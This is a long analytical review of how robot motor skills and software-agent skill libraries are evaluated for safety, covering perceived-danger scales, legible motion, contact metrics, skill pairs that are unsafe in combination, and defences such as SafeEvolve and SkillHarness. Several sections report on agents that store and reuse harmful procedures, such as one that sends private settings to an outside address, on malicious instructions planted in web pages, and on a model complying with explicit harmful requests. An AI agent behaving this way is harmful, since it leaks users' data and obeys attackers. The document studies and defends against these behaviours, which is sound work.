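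A robot can seem dangerous to people without endangering them. For *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot carry a screwdriver towards 21 people, one at a time, and drop it about a metre in front of them. The robot walked at 0.5 metres per second in one trial and 2 metres per second in the other. It was never on a collision course, and the participants knew about its safeguards. They still rated it as more dangerous when it walked faster, at 2.37 compared with 2.09 on a six-point scale. Both ratings are low, but the effect is moderate, at about 0.55 standard deviations of the differences between each participant's two ratings.

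People can also trust a robot more than its reliability warrants. If a robot moves smoothly and nods at everyone it meets but drops one glass in ten, a visitor has a 73% chance of seeing three deliveries in a row without a drop, and may then trust it to hand over hot coffee. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports that neither explanations nor a human-like appearance consistently makes people's trust match a system's reliability. Misplaced confidence can be dangerous. Molan and colleagues cite research in which new drivers crashed more often after skid training, possibly because it made them feel safer.

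### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is Godspeed, which has separate parts for how human-like, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. The safety part asks people to rate their own emotional state on three scales from 1 to 5: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised.

The third pair causes trouble because it runs the other way, with the calm word first. Researchers have to reverse its scores before adding them to the others. A common check for such problems is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items in a questionnaire agree:

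α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total)

Here k is the number of items. Suppose three items each have a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.5 when all three are scored in the same direction. The total then has a variance of 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. If the researchers forget to reverse the scores on the third item, the variance of the total drops to 2 and alpha becomes −0.75.

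*Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports an alpha of −0.27 for the safety part of its questionnaire, which the researchers traced to a miscoded item, and 0.72 for the version they used. Correct coding doesn't always bring alpha up to the usual minimum of 0.7. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), a study with 38 people, alpha for the safety part was only 0.63 after reversal, though the other four parts of the questionnaire all exceeded 0.7.

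Researchers also give the same questionnaire items different names. *Social Navigation for Tour-guide Robot* (2026) uses Godspeed's "machinelike/humanlike" and "fake/natural" pairs to measure how easy a robot is to follow. Readers therefore need to check which questions people answered as well as what the paper calls the result.

The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) measures how strongly people associate a robot with words for warmth, competence and discomfort. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026) uses a short form with six words, including "compassionate", "reliable", "scary" and "awkward", each rated from 1 to 7. If researchers average "scary" and "awkward" into one discomfort score, a robot that people find scary can score the same as one they find only awkward.

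Molan and colleagues think both questionnaires treat safety as a small part of something larger, so they wrote a 12-item scale for perceived danger alone. It covers emotions ("How nervous did you feel?"), the threat of injury, how menacing the robot seemed and how alert the person felt. They tested it on three videos, which 104 people ranked by danger and another 124 by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better than Godspeed did. However, the researchers had also used all three videos to choose the scale's items, so a comparison on new videos would be fairer. The new scale also naturally gives finer scores, because it has 12 questions and Godspeed has three.

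### Behaviour and body signals

People usually fill in a questionnaire after the encounter, so it can't show when they became uneasy, but a record of their movement can. *Safe Spot* (2024) put trackers on a four-legged robot and on each participant's belt, and recorded both positions ten times a second. Researchers can use such a record to calculate how much distance people kept and when they stepped back.

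How close someone stands to a robot is an ambiguous sign of fear, because people may step back out of courtesy or stay close to a frightening robot to keep an eye on it. Stopping the robot is also ambiguous. The RoboColosseum evaluators stopped attempts that risked damage, and they could do so without feeling afraid.

Signals from the body also provide a continuous record. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) uses heart electrical activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweat, as signs of stress. These signals don't depend on whether people are willing to admit fear, but excitement and brisk walking affect them too. Comparing each person's signals with those from the same walk without a robot would remove some of this ambiguity.

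Pandey and colleagues try to connect the physical measurements to people's feelings with a formula. For a robot and a person moving towards each other, the safety score is

S = [(d − b − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ

where d is the distance between them in metres and b is the distance the robot needs to stop. The score cannot go below 0 or above 1. The two constants come from research on personal space. The exponent ρ describes the person. If the robot stands still 2.08 metres away, S is 0.5 for someone with a ρ of 1, 0.25 for a more nervous person with a ρ of 2, and 0.71 for a more relaxed one with a ρ of 0.5.

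The researchers estimated ρ from the ratings of 61 people who played bystanders or casualties in a simulated rescue. The robot used a conventional planner, not a learned policy. Predictable, consistent behaviour made people feel safer, but those in the casualty role felt less safe with repeated exposure to the robot. Pedestrians in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) didn't become more comfortable over five trials in a hallway either, so a team can't assume that people will get used to its robot.

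The formula is limited to distance and speed, so a robot that rolls past someone gets the same score as one that walks past at the same speed and distance.

### Legibility and predictability

People may feel uneasy around a robot because they can't tell what it is about to do. Motion is legible if a watcher can infer the goal from it, and predictable if a watcher who already knows the goal would expect it. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) write that, for a goal g, a legible robot chooses the motion s that maximises P(g | s), and a predictable robot chooses the one that maximises P(s | g).

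Suppose two people sit side by side and a robot brings a drink to the one on the left. The straight path is predictable, but at first it looks almost the same as the path to the person on the right. Swinging out to the left is more legible because it makes the robot's goal clear sooner, although someone who already knew the goal might wonder why the robot took a detour. When the possible goals lie at opposite ends of a corridor, the direct path is both predictable and legible.

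To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of what the watcher believes. Goyal and colleagues use

P(g | s) = exp(−C(s, g)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(s, g′)/λ)

C is the cost of the motion for a given goal, so a motion that makes little sense for a goal makes that goal less probable. The sum covers all possible goals, and λ represents inattention. Suppose a robot's motion has a cost of 1 if its goal is to pass on the left and 3 if its goal is to pass on the right. An attentive pedestrian with a λ of 1 gives "left" a probability of 88%, while someone looking at a phone, with a λ of 4, gives it only 62%.

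To test legibility, researchers show people part of a motion and ask what comes next. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), participants watched short videos and chose among answers such as "turn left" and "let the pedestrian go ahead". They also rated their confidence in their answer and their trust in the robot. To test predictability, researchers instead tell people the goal and ask how well the motion matches what they expected.

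Goyal and colleagues tested legibility in person, with 45 people in each of two studies. Participants walked up and down a hallway while a robot came the other way. When the robot signalled which side it would pass on, instead of its final destination, people moved more smoothly and found it more competent and less demanding. In the second study, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

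The evidence that legibility makes people feel safer is mixed. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes an experiment in which legible motion cut the time people needed to infer a robot's goal by 33% but did not improve perceived safety. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other work that did find an improvement. In a live demonstration described in *ExpressMM* (2026), observers found a robot's intentions easy to understand but gave largely neutral ratings for comfort and safety. This makes sense because people who can tell that a fast robot is coming towards them may be more frightened.

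Legible motion can also take longer. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot shared control of an arm, and legible motion reduced the person's effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

### Working beside a learned policy

Most of the robots above followed hand-written planners, but the robot arm in *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had learned from 100 human demonstrations. Sixteen people each assembled a radio with its help. The robot watched what the person was doing and fetched parts and handed over tools without instructions.

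The robot's policy, a version of π0.5, predicts 16 small movements at a time. In one condition, the robot carried out four before using a new camera image. In the other, it carried out up to 12, which took about 0.8 seconds. Longer sequences make the motion smoother, but the robot reacts more slowly and may start a handover too early. The researchers therefore steered the 12-movement version towards waiting positions until the person seemed ready.

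Everyone completed the radio in both conditions. The 12-movement version was faster and needed fewer resets, but it bumped people's hands eight times in total, compared with once for the other version. The effect is again about 0.55 standard deviations. Even so, 11 of the 16 participants preferred the 12-movement version because it was smoother and faster. Most of the bumps were light, and nobody mentioned them as a source of discomfort in the interviews.

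Ratings of workload, usability and teamwork didn't differ significantly between the versions. But a study of 16 people will usually detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, and none of these questionnaires measured perceived safety. The preference is also uncertain, since a split of 11 to 5 or wider would occur about 21% of the time if people chose at random. The study is good evidence that people can tolerate light bumps from a helpful robot, but it doesn't show that they felt equally safe with both versions.

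In *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025), ratings followed the physical measurements more closely. A network trained on expert data adjusted the settings of a robot's navigation system, and ten groups of participants compared it blind with a method based on trial-and-error learning. Pedestrians and users both ranked three methods for perceived safety in the same order as the safety metrics. The match is encouraging, but a random ranking of three methods would produce it one time in six.

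Keeping more distance doesn't always make people more comfortable around a robot. In *Online Context Learning for Socially Compliant Navigation* (2024), 12 people walked around a room while a robot with a learned policy crossed it. They rated the robot about the same whichever method controlled it, and generally thought it could have come closer before moving out of their way.

Similar ratings may also mean that people didn't notice a difference. In *Look Further* (2026), 42 people met a delivery robot in a residential setting, and many said afterwards that they could barely tell its behaviours apart.

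### The view from above and the view up close

Preference comparisons usually rely on video, and the viewpoint can change which option people prefer. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people a robot passing through two groups of pedestrians. Participants saw the same paths from above and through the eyes of two pedestrians, the nearest to the robot (0.95 metres away at its closest) and the farthest (about 2.5 metres). One path came from a learned policy and another from a conventional planner.

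The participants rated how well words such as "scary" and "creepy" described the robot. They found it more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position than from above, by 0.45 standard deviations. Ratings from above were almost identical to those from the farthest pedestrian's position. An overhead video may therefore be a reasonable guide to how someone at a comfortable distance feels, but it understates the reaction of someone the robot passes very closely.

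Factors other than distance also affected the ratings. From the nearest position, people found the learned path slightly more sociable than the planner's, although both passed equally close, perhaps because the learned path moved aside earlier. From the same position, participants rated the robot 0.66 standard deviations more sociable when it nodded at them, but not significantly less disturbing. A team that measured only sociability could easily mistake the nod for a safety improvement.

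A virtual robot can't hit anyone, so this study doesn't directly compare video with real encounters. Molan and colleagues used both videos and a real robot, but with different behaviours in each. Neither study shows how much ratings of the same behaviour change when people stand next to the robot instead of watching it on a screen.

### Contact as the test of safety

Formal safety standards deal mainly with injury. Pandey and colleagues note that people may still feel unsafe around robots that meet standards strict enough to limit even the worst collision to a minor injury. A limit on contact force cannot measure comfort, because a robot can make people uncomfortable without touching them. The robot with the screwdriver would meet such a limit at both speeds.

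Researchers also use contact to evaluate learned policies. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, present 164 hours of demonstrations in which a two-armed robot works with a person nearby. They divide each task into steps and apply three pass-or-fail criteria to every step the robot performs:

- **Task:** the robot handles the object correctly.
- **Workflow:** it acts in the right order, at the right time and in response to the right cue.
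- **Safety:** it touches neither the person nor anything the person is holding, except as the task requires.

A trial succeeds only if every step meets all three. The table shows the results for π0.5 after training on these demonstrations, with 20 trials per task.

| The robot's task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lift dishes while the person lays a napkin underneath | 95% |
| Dust a shelf while the person lifts objects off it | 45% |
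| Sort cans while the person sorts bottles | 65% |
| Pack a box while the person packs another | 85% |
| Serve the donut the person points to | 95% |
| Put bread in the container the person points to | 70% |

For the two tasks in which the person and the robot work in parallel, Song and colleagues also report a yield rate. A conflict occurs when the person's arm enters the robot's workspace, and the yield rate is the share of conflicts in which the robot visibly retreats instead of colliding. The π0.5 policy retreated in all 92 conflicts. The GR00T N1.6 policy retreated in 89% of conflicts during sorting and 95% during packing.

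In an early version of the sorting task, the operators giving demonstrations paused when someone approached, and the trained policy often collided with the person. After the operators started pulling the robot's arms back, the policy learned to do the same.

These are good results for avoiding contact, but 92 conflicts without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. The same person worked beside the robot in all the main trials, following a set procedure. Someone unfamiliar with the task might reach in less predictably. In a later test, two people took turns beside the robot, and their movements sometimes overlapped. The robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts, and the two collisions happened while both people were moving.

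None of the criteria covers comfort. A robot passes whether it pulls back a centimetre from someone's wrist or slows down half a metre away. A light bump on the hand fails the whole trial, although most participants in the radio study preferred the version that bumped them more often. Contact is still worth counting, because a light bump may become a hard one at higher speed, but a team that wants to know how people feel also has to ask them.

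### No bystanders in skill discovery

No skill-discovery paper appears to have used Godspeed, RoSAS or any of the other comfort measures, probably mainly because most of these skills exist only in simulation, where no person is near the robot. In the hazard tests by Hussonnois and colleagues, for example, the hazards were circles on the floor. People steered skills by hand in the game-based study, but they did so from outside the simulation.

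Virtual reality would let researchers test comfort before building a robot. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 44 people gave feedback to a robot in virtual reality and then completed an eight-item questionnaire on perceived safety. A skill-discovery team could have a virtual robot walk past participants in one trial and roll past them in another, at the same speed and distance. Both trials would score the same on state coverage and the distance-and-speed formula, so any difference in how safe people felt would come from the way the robot moved.

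## Judging a whole skill library

A controller can choose any skill in its library, so one dangerous skill matters even if the rest are excellent. Testing skills one at a time won't reveal faults that appear only when one skill follows another, or when the library has grown so large that the agent picks the wrong skill.

### Mean, share and worst case

A team can summarise a library by its mean score, its share of acceptable skills, or its worst skill. Suppose experts grade skills from 1 to 10 and accept any that score 5 or higher. The table shows three imaginary libraries of twenty skills.

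| Library | Mean grade | Acceptable skills | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: twenty skills at 7 | 7.0 | 100% | 7 |
| B: nineteen at 8, one at 1 | 7.65 | 95% | 1 |
| C: twelve at 10, eight at 4 | 7.6 | 60% | 4 |

Library B has the highest mean even though it contains the worst skill. It also beats C on the share of acceptable skills, because that measure counts a skill that narrowly misses the standard the same as one that injures somebody. The worst grade puts C ahead of B but does not show that C has eight failing skills. The worst grade also tends to fall as a library grows, since adding a skill can never raise the minimum.

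The best summary depends on how the agent will choose skills. A person who knows which skill to avoid can use library B safely. A controller trained only on a task reward isn't trained to avoid the bad skill, and may use it often if it is fast. If the controller uses that skill half the time, the average grade weighted by use is 4.5 rather than 7.65. Nobody can calculate this weighted average before the task is known, so it makes sense to report all three numbers.

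Small risks also add up across a library. If each of 20 skills has an independent 5% chance of being unacceptable, the chance that at least one is unacceptable is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. With 50 skills, it is 92%. To keep the chance at 5% for a library of 20, each skill could have only about a 0.26% chance of being unacceptable.

Motor skills usually share one network, so their faults are unlikely to be independent. If the cheetah rolls in one skill, it probably rolls in others too. In the extreme case, either all 20 skills are unacceptable or none are, and the chance that the library contains a bad skill is only 5%. Watching any one skill would then expose the problem. But if exactly one skill in 20 is bad, a reviewer who watches three at random will miss it 85% of the time.

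### Transitions between skills

A library of 20 skills has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered transitions between different skills. The order matters. For example, the boxing humanoid leans back when it switches between two skills in one direction and punches when it switches in the other. There are 7,220 sequences of three skills in which no skill immediately follows itself.

Watching a ten-second clip of every transition would take just over an hour, but one clip without a failure is weak evidence that a transition is safe. Showing that each transition fails less than about 1% of the time would take roughly 300 runs of each without a failure, or 114,000 runs in total. The timing of the switch also matters, because a robot with one foot in the air may fall where a robot standing on both feet would not.

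Testing random sequences of skills takes less work, but it only measures how safe transitions are on average. Suppose one of the 380 transitions always ends in a fall and the rest are safe. A run with two random switches will include the bad one about once in 190 runs, so the library will look 99.5% safe. But a controller that needs this transition for its task will fall every time. A team could therefore record which transitions the controller uses and test those most heavily.

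### Safe skills that combine badly

Software agents have a similar problem. One skill might only read private files and another might only send data, but an agent with both could leak the files.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that two skills can each be safe alone but unsafe in combination, so checking them separately can't reveal the added risk. It also proves that if the combination is safe, each skill is safe too, because the combination can do everything that either skill can do alone.

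To estimate how common this is, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A program looked for eight capabilities in each skill, such as reading files or sending data, and checked for ten forbidden combinations. The 651 skills that passed on their own form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 22% of those pairs. A person then reviewed 200 flagged cases with the help of two language models, and the researchers estimate from this review that only about 18% of the warnings were real risks. They estimate that roughly 8,600 pairs, or 4% of the total, are risky, though this figure depends on an extra assumption about pairs with several warnings.

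A risky pair of skills doesn't always lead to harm. When Wang and colleagues gave agents an explicit harmful request, one AI model began to carry it out in all 39 trials and another refused. In a separate control, agents complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. For explicit requests like this, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the pair of skills.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) argues that safety also depends on the task that connects the skills. For example, a skill that lists file names may be unrelated to a reporting skill until a task puts those names into a report. Testing every pair once would miss such cases. Testing each pair in both orders would double the number of ClawHub pairs to 423,150, even without considering the task.

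### Measures for libraries that grow

A robot's library usually stops changing when training ends, but many software agents add and rewrite skills as they work. In an August 2026 survey, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, define the usefulness of a skill s as the gain in performance minus a cost:

U(s) = E[R(with s) − R(without s)] − λ × Cost(s)

R is the agent's score on a task, E is an average over tasks, and the cost includes the time and text needed to find and use the skill. λ sets how much the cost matters. If a skill raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70% and the weighted cost is 0.03, its usefulness is 0.07.

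The same formula works for a whole library, but the usefulness of the individual skills may not add up to the usefulness of the library. Suppose two near-identical skills each add ten percentage points when used alone, but only ten in total when used together. Removing either one changes nothing, so both would look useless in a test that removes one skill at a time.

*SkillsBench*, a benchmark described in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), runs the same tasks with no skills, with curated skills and with skills written by a model. Another study, summarised in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), adds an irrelevant skill of about the same length, which helps show whether a gain comes from the content or only from the extra text.

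Skills don't always help. Badhe and colleagues describe a study of more than 120 cybersecurity exercises in which results with and without skills differed by 8.9 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.71). The survey attributes this to detailed error messages that already showed the agent what to fix. That is plausible, but the result doesn't rule out a modest gain from the skills.

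Three other measures help to explain why a library has a high or low gain:

- **Reuse** is how often later tasks use stored skills.
- **Redundancy** is the share of skills that nearly duplicate another.
- **Retrieval accuracy** is the share of tasks for which the agent finds the skill it needs.

Suppose a library has 100 skills, 40 of them near-copies of others, and the agent uses 25 different skills over its next 200 tasks. The library's redundancy is 40% and its reuse rate is 25%. The other 75 skills may still be useful. If the agent deletes skills because it rarely uses them, it might delete its procedure for recovering lost data.

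Near-copies also make the right skill harder to find. Badhe and colleagues report that, in a test with 80,000 skills, retrieval accuracy dropped by 31% to 44% when the search used only names and short descriptions instead of the full text. Experiments that give the agent the right skill may therefore overestimate how well an agent performs when it has to search.

Many systems also run a pass-or-fail check before storing a skill. The check can be a software test, a language model's verdict or a human review. Only two of the 19 systems compared in the survey include human review at this stage. According to the survey, language models used as judges often miss subtle errors and hidden malicious instructions.

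### Automatic checks and task success

Automatic checks can raise task success considerably. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a skill and tries it on a task. A separate session of the same model, which can't see the skill, writes tests for the output and explains any failures. Once the output passes these tests, the program runs a hidden test and reports only a pass or fail to the first session. If the output fails, the second session writes harder tests and the cycle continues, for at most five rounds of hidden testing.

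The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 85 tasks from *SkillsBench*. Skill-Creator is a tool from Anthropic that helps people write skills.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skills | 30.6% |
| Skills from Skill-Creator without human review | 34.1% |
| Background documents but no skills | 42.4% |
| Skills written by people | 53.5% |
| Skills developed with automatic tests | 71.1% |

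The new method's pass rate fell to 41.1% in a single run without the second session's tests, so the detailed feedback probably matters a lot.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that agents can create better skills than people can. Skill-Creator normally asks a person to review drafts, select test cases and approve changes. The researchers automated these steps so that no method would have human help during the experiment. The 34.1% therefore measures how well the tool works without human review and doesn't show whether that review is useful.

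The skills written by people were also at a disadvantage, because nobody revised them after seeing the hidden test results. The new method used those results to help choose which version of a skill to keep, and that version was then graded with the same tests on the same task. The background documents explain part of the gain over the agent with no skills. The skills helped six other AI models by 35 to 44 percentage points, which is good evidence that the skills contain useful procedures. However, those models attempted the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skills help with new ones, and it didn't measure safety.

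In one task, an automatic check was first too lenient and later too strict. The agent had to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places. Its answer passed all 15 of the second session's tests, which allowed an error of 1%, but failed the hidden test. Later, the second session rejected an answer of 3.24156 days because its own, less accurate method gave 3.24158.

### How practice stores unsafe habits

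In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent can complete a task and store a harmful procedure in the process. Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a project in a way that also sends private settings to an outside address. The agent saves the whole procedure as a skill. When someone later asks only for the standard set-up, the agent follows the skill and sends out the private settings again.

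To trace this process, the researchers erased everything except the skill library between tasks. They built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated between harmful and harmless requests and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

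When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is strong evidence that most of the harm came from earlier practice. In a follow-up with two combinations, a few harmful tasks were enough to cause most of the increase. The first three raised the rate of harm by 19 percentage points, and the next six by only 6 more.

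Learning skills raised success on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it also made agents complete more harmful tasks in 17. Measuring usefulness alone would have hidden the increase in harmful tasks completed. Counting unsafe skills can be misleading too, because one combination produced very general unsafe skills but never retrieved them in the new session.

The researchers' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it uses them. A language model gives each new skill a risk score and marks unsafe passages, which another step can delete or narrow. If a task later ends in harm, SafeEvolve adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent retrieved for that task. It retires a skill when its harm count or risk score gets too high, or its estimated usefulness gets too low.

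Counting a harmful task against every skill retrieved for it can get harmless skills retired. Suppose an agent retrieves a date-formatting skill for all of its 100 tasks and an unsafe set-up skill for ten, five of which end in harm. If those are the only harmful tasks, both skills have a harm count of 5, and a rule that retires skills at 5 would remove both. Dividing each count by the skill's number of uses gives 5% for the date skill and 50% for the set-up skill. Repeating the harmful tasks without each skill in turn would give better evidence of which one caused the harm, but would require extra runs.

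The next table shows one agent's results in the new session, averaged over two learning methods with 75 tasks each. SecureClaw is an existing security tool based on written rules, and SafeEvolve-UP is a version of SafeEvolve designed to preserve useful skills.

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve using only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
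| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm by about four fifths, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The paper's abstract gives a change in usefulness of at most 0.4 percentage points, but that figure covers only the learning phase. Much of the loss in the new session seems to come from retiring skills. With retirement switched off, the agent completed 60.7% of tasks and caused harm in 5.3%. SafeEvolve-UP recovers most of the loss by testing repaired skills on harmless tasks and quarantining doubtful skills before retiring them.

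SecureClaw did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both harm and completed tasks, although the difference in harm is only one task out of 150. SafeEvolve mostly kept the agent from retrieving unsafe skills, while SecureClaw seems to have been better at preventing harm after retrieval. If all the harm came from retrieved unsafe skills, about 60% of those retrievals led to harm without protection, 46% with SafeEvolve and 19% with SecureClaw. Combining them might therefore work better than using either alone.

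### Conditions for using a skill

Some skills are dangerous only in certain situations, so deleting them would be wasteful. *SKILLHARNESS* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) stores each skill with information about when an agent may use it, for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Each entry includes steps that worked, signs that the task is complete, lessons from failures and "risk guards", which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill, such as having the user's consent to submit data. If a condition doesn't hold, the agent ignores the stored steps and works out what to do from the current screen.

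Only 1 of the 46 skills learned with SkillHarness broke the benchmark's safety rules, compared with 17 of 39 for SkillWeaver and 12 of 16 for ASI, two earlier methods for learning skills. The paper reports this as a 57.1% reduction, but 57.1 is the gap in percentage points between SkillHarness's 2.2% and the other methods' average of 59.3%. The relative reduction is about 96%. It isn't clear how much of the labelling was done by people, because the paper describes it as manual review in one place and as analysis by a language model in another.

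The skills also helped agents on a benchmark with rules for each website. Agents that had chosen their own practice tasks completed 26.4% of the test tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 11.5% for agents with no skills. Agents with SkillWeaver's skills completed only 8.2%, fewer than those with no skills.

A test with malicious instructions placed in web pages suggests that knowing when to use a skill matters more than having its exact steps. Removing the stored conditions and lessons from entries raised the attackers' success rate from 1.2% to 10.8%. Removing the reusable code for individual actions changed neither that rate nor task success.

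Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack can get past the guards, which reflect only risks encountered during learning. The program also stores guards only when someone has supplied a safety policy, so it may never create one for a hazard that the policy's author overlooked.

### People as reviewers of stored skills

A skill that passes its first check can still become worse when the agent rewrites it. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each skill a set of tests, usually eight, based on its past successes and failures. A new version must pass them before it replaces the old one. In 12 comparisons, this raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5. However, because each skill has its own tests, they can miss problems that arise when several skills change at once.

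When a new version fails a test in a way that seems repairable, the program gives the agent the input, the expected behaviour and what went wrong. This information would probably also help a person reviewing the change, because it points to a specific problem.

The tests apply only after the agent has proposed a change. Developers who maintain skills themselves first have to find the problems. In interviews for *SkillLens* (2026), five people who had created or updated skills said their main difficulty was working out which errors and which skills deserved attention.

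Unsafe instructions may also look ordinary. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps would seem to a reviewer. The average was 3.9 for the unprotected agent in the table, but this rating doesn't measure what people actually notice. Separately, three people labelled about 100 skills as safe or unsafe without knowing which method had produced them. Compared with their majority verdict, the study's original model judge missed five unsafe skills and wrongly flagged four safe ones. The three people knew they were looking for harm, so a busy developer might miss more.

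Review time is another limit. For the orbital-period task, people had written five skills with 1,096 lines of documentation, while the automatically developed skill had 206 lines of instructions and code. At ten lines a minute, a person would need almost two hours to read the five skills and about 20 minutes to read the automatically developed one. Checking pairs of skills would take far longer. The program that screened the ClawHub pairs produced 78,878 warnings, because one pair can match several forbidden combinations. At one minute per warning, a person would need about 1,300 hours to review them, and roughly four in five would be false alarms.

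### Reading code and watching motion

People can read a skill written as text or code before an agent runs it, and can find even an instruction that applies only once a year. They have to watch a motor skill to know what it does, and clips show only what happened in those runs.

Reading a software skill is not enough to judge it, so it needs trial runs as well. Badhe and colleagues point out that no current format lets a program fully verify a skill's written instructions or trigger conditions before use. Different AI models may also respond differently to the same skill.

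In both fields, a skill's safety depends on context. A skill that deletes old files is safe in a test folder and harmful in one that holds the only copy of someone's thesis. A walking skill is safe in an empty hall but not at the top of a staircase.

Stored conditions should therefore be useful for robots too. A skill for fast walking could require a dry floor, an empty gripper and nobody within a metre. The robot would have to judge these conditions from its sensors, which can be wrong. It would also need to keep checking them while it moves, since a person may step into its path.

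Removing a motor skill is harder than deleting a file. If the library has a fixed list of codes, a team can stop the controller from choosing one of them. But if the codes form a continuum, blocking one may not be enough, because nearby codes may produce almost the same movement. Retraining the network to correct one skill can change all the others, so the team would have to test the whole library again, including the transitions between skills. Fixed tests like those Yi and colleagues use for software could make this easier if the team ran them in a simulator after every change.

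No study appears to have measured how well people review a library of motor skills. A team could test this by adding known faults to a library, some in single skills and some only in the transitions between skills, then recording how many faults each reviewer finds and how long they take.
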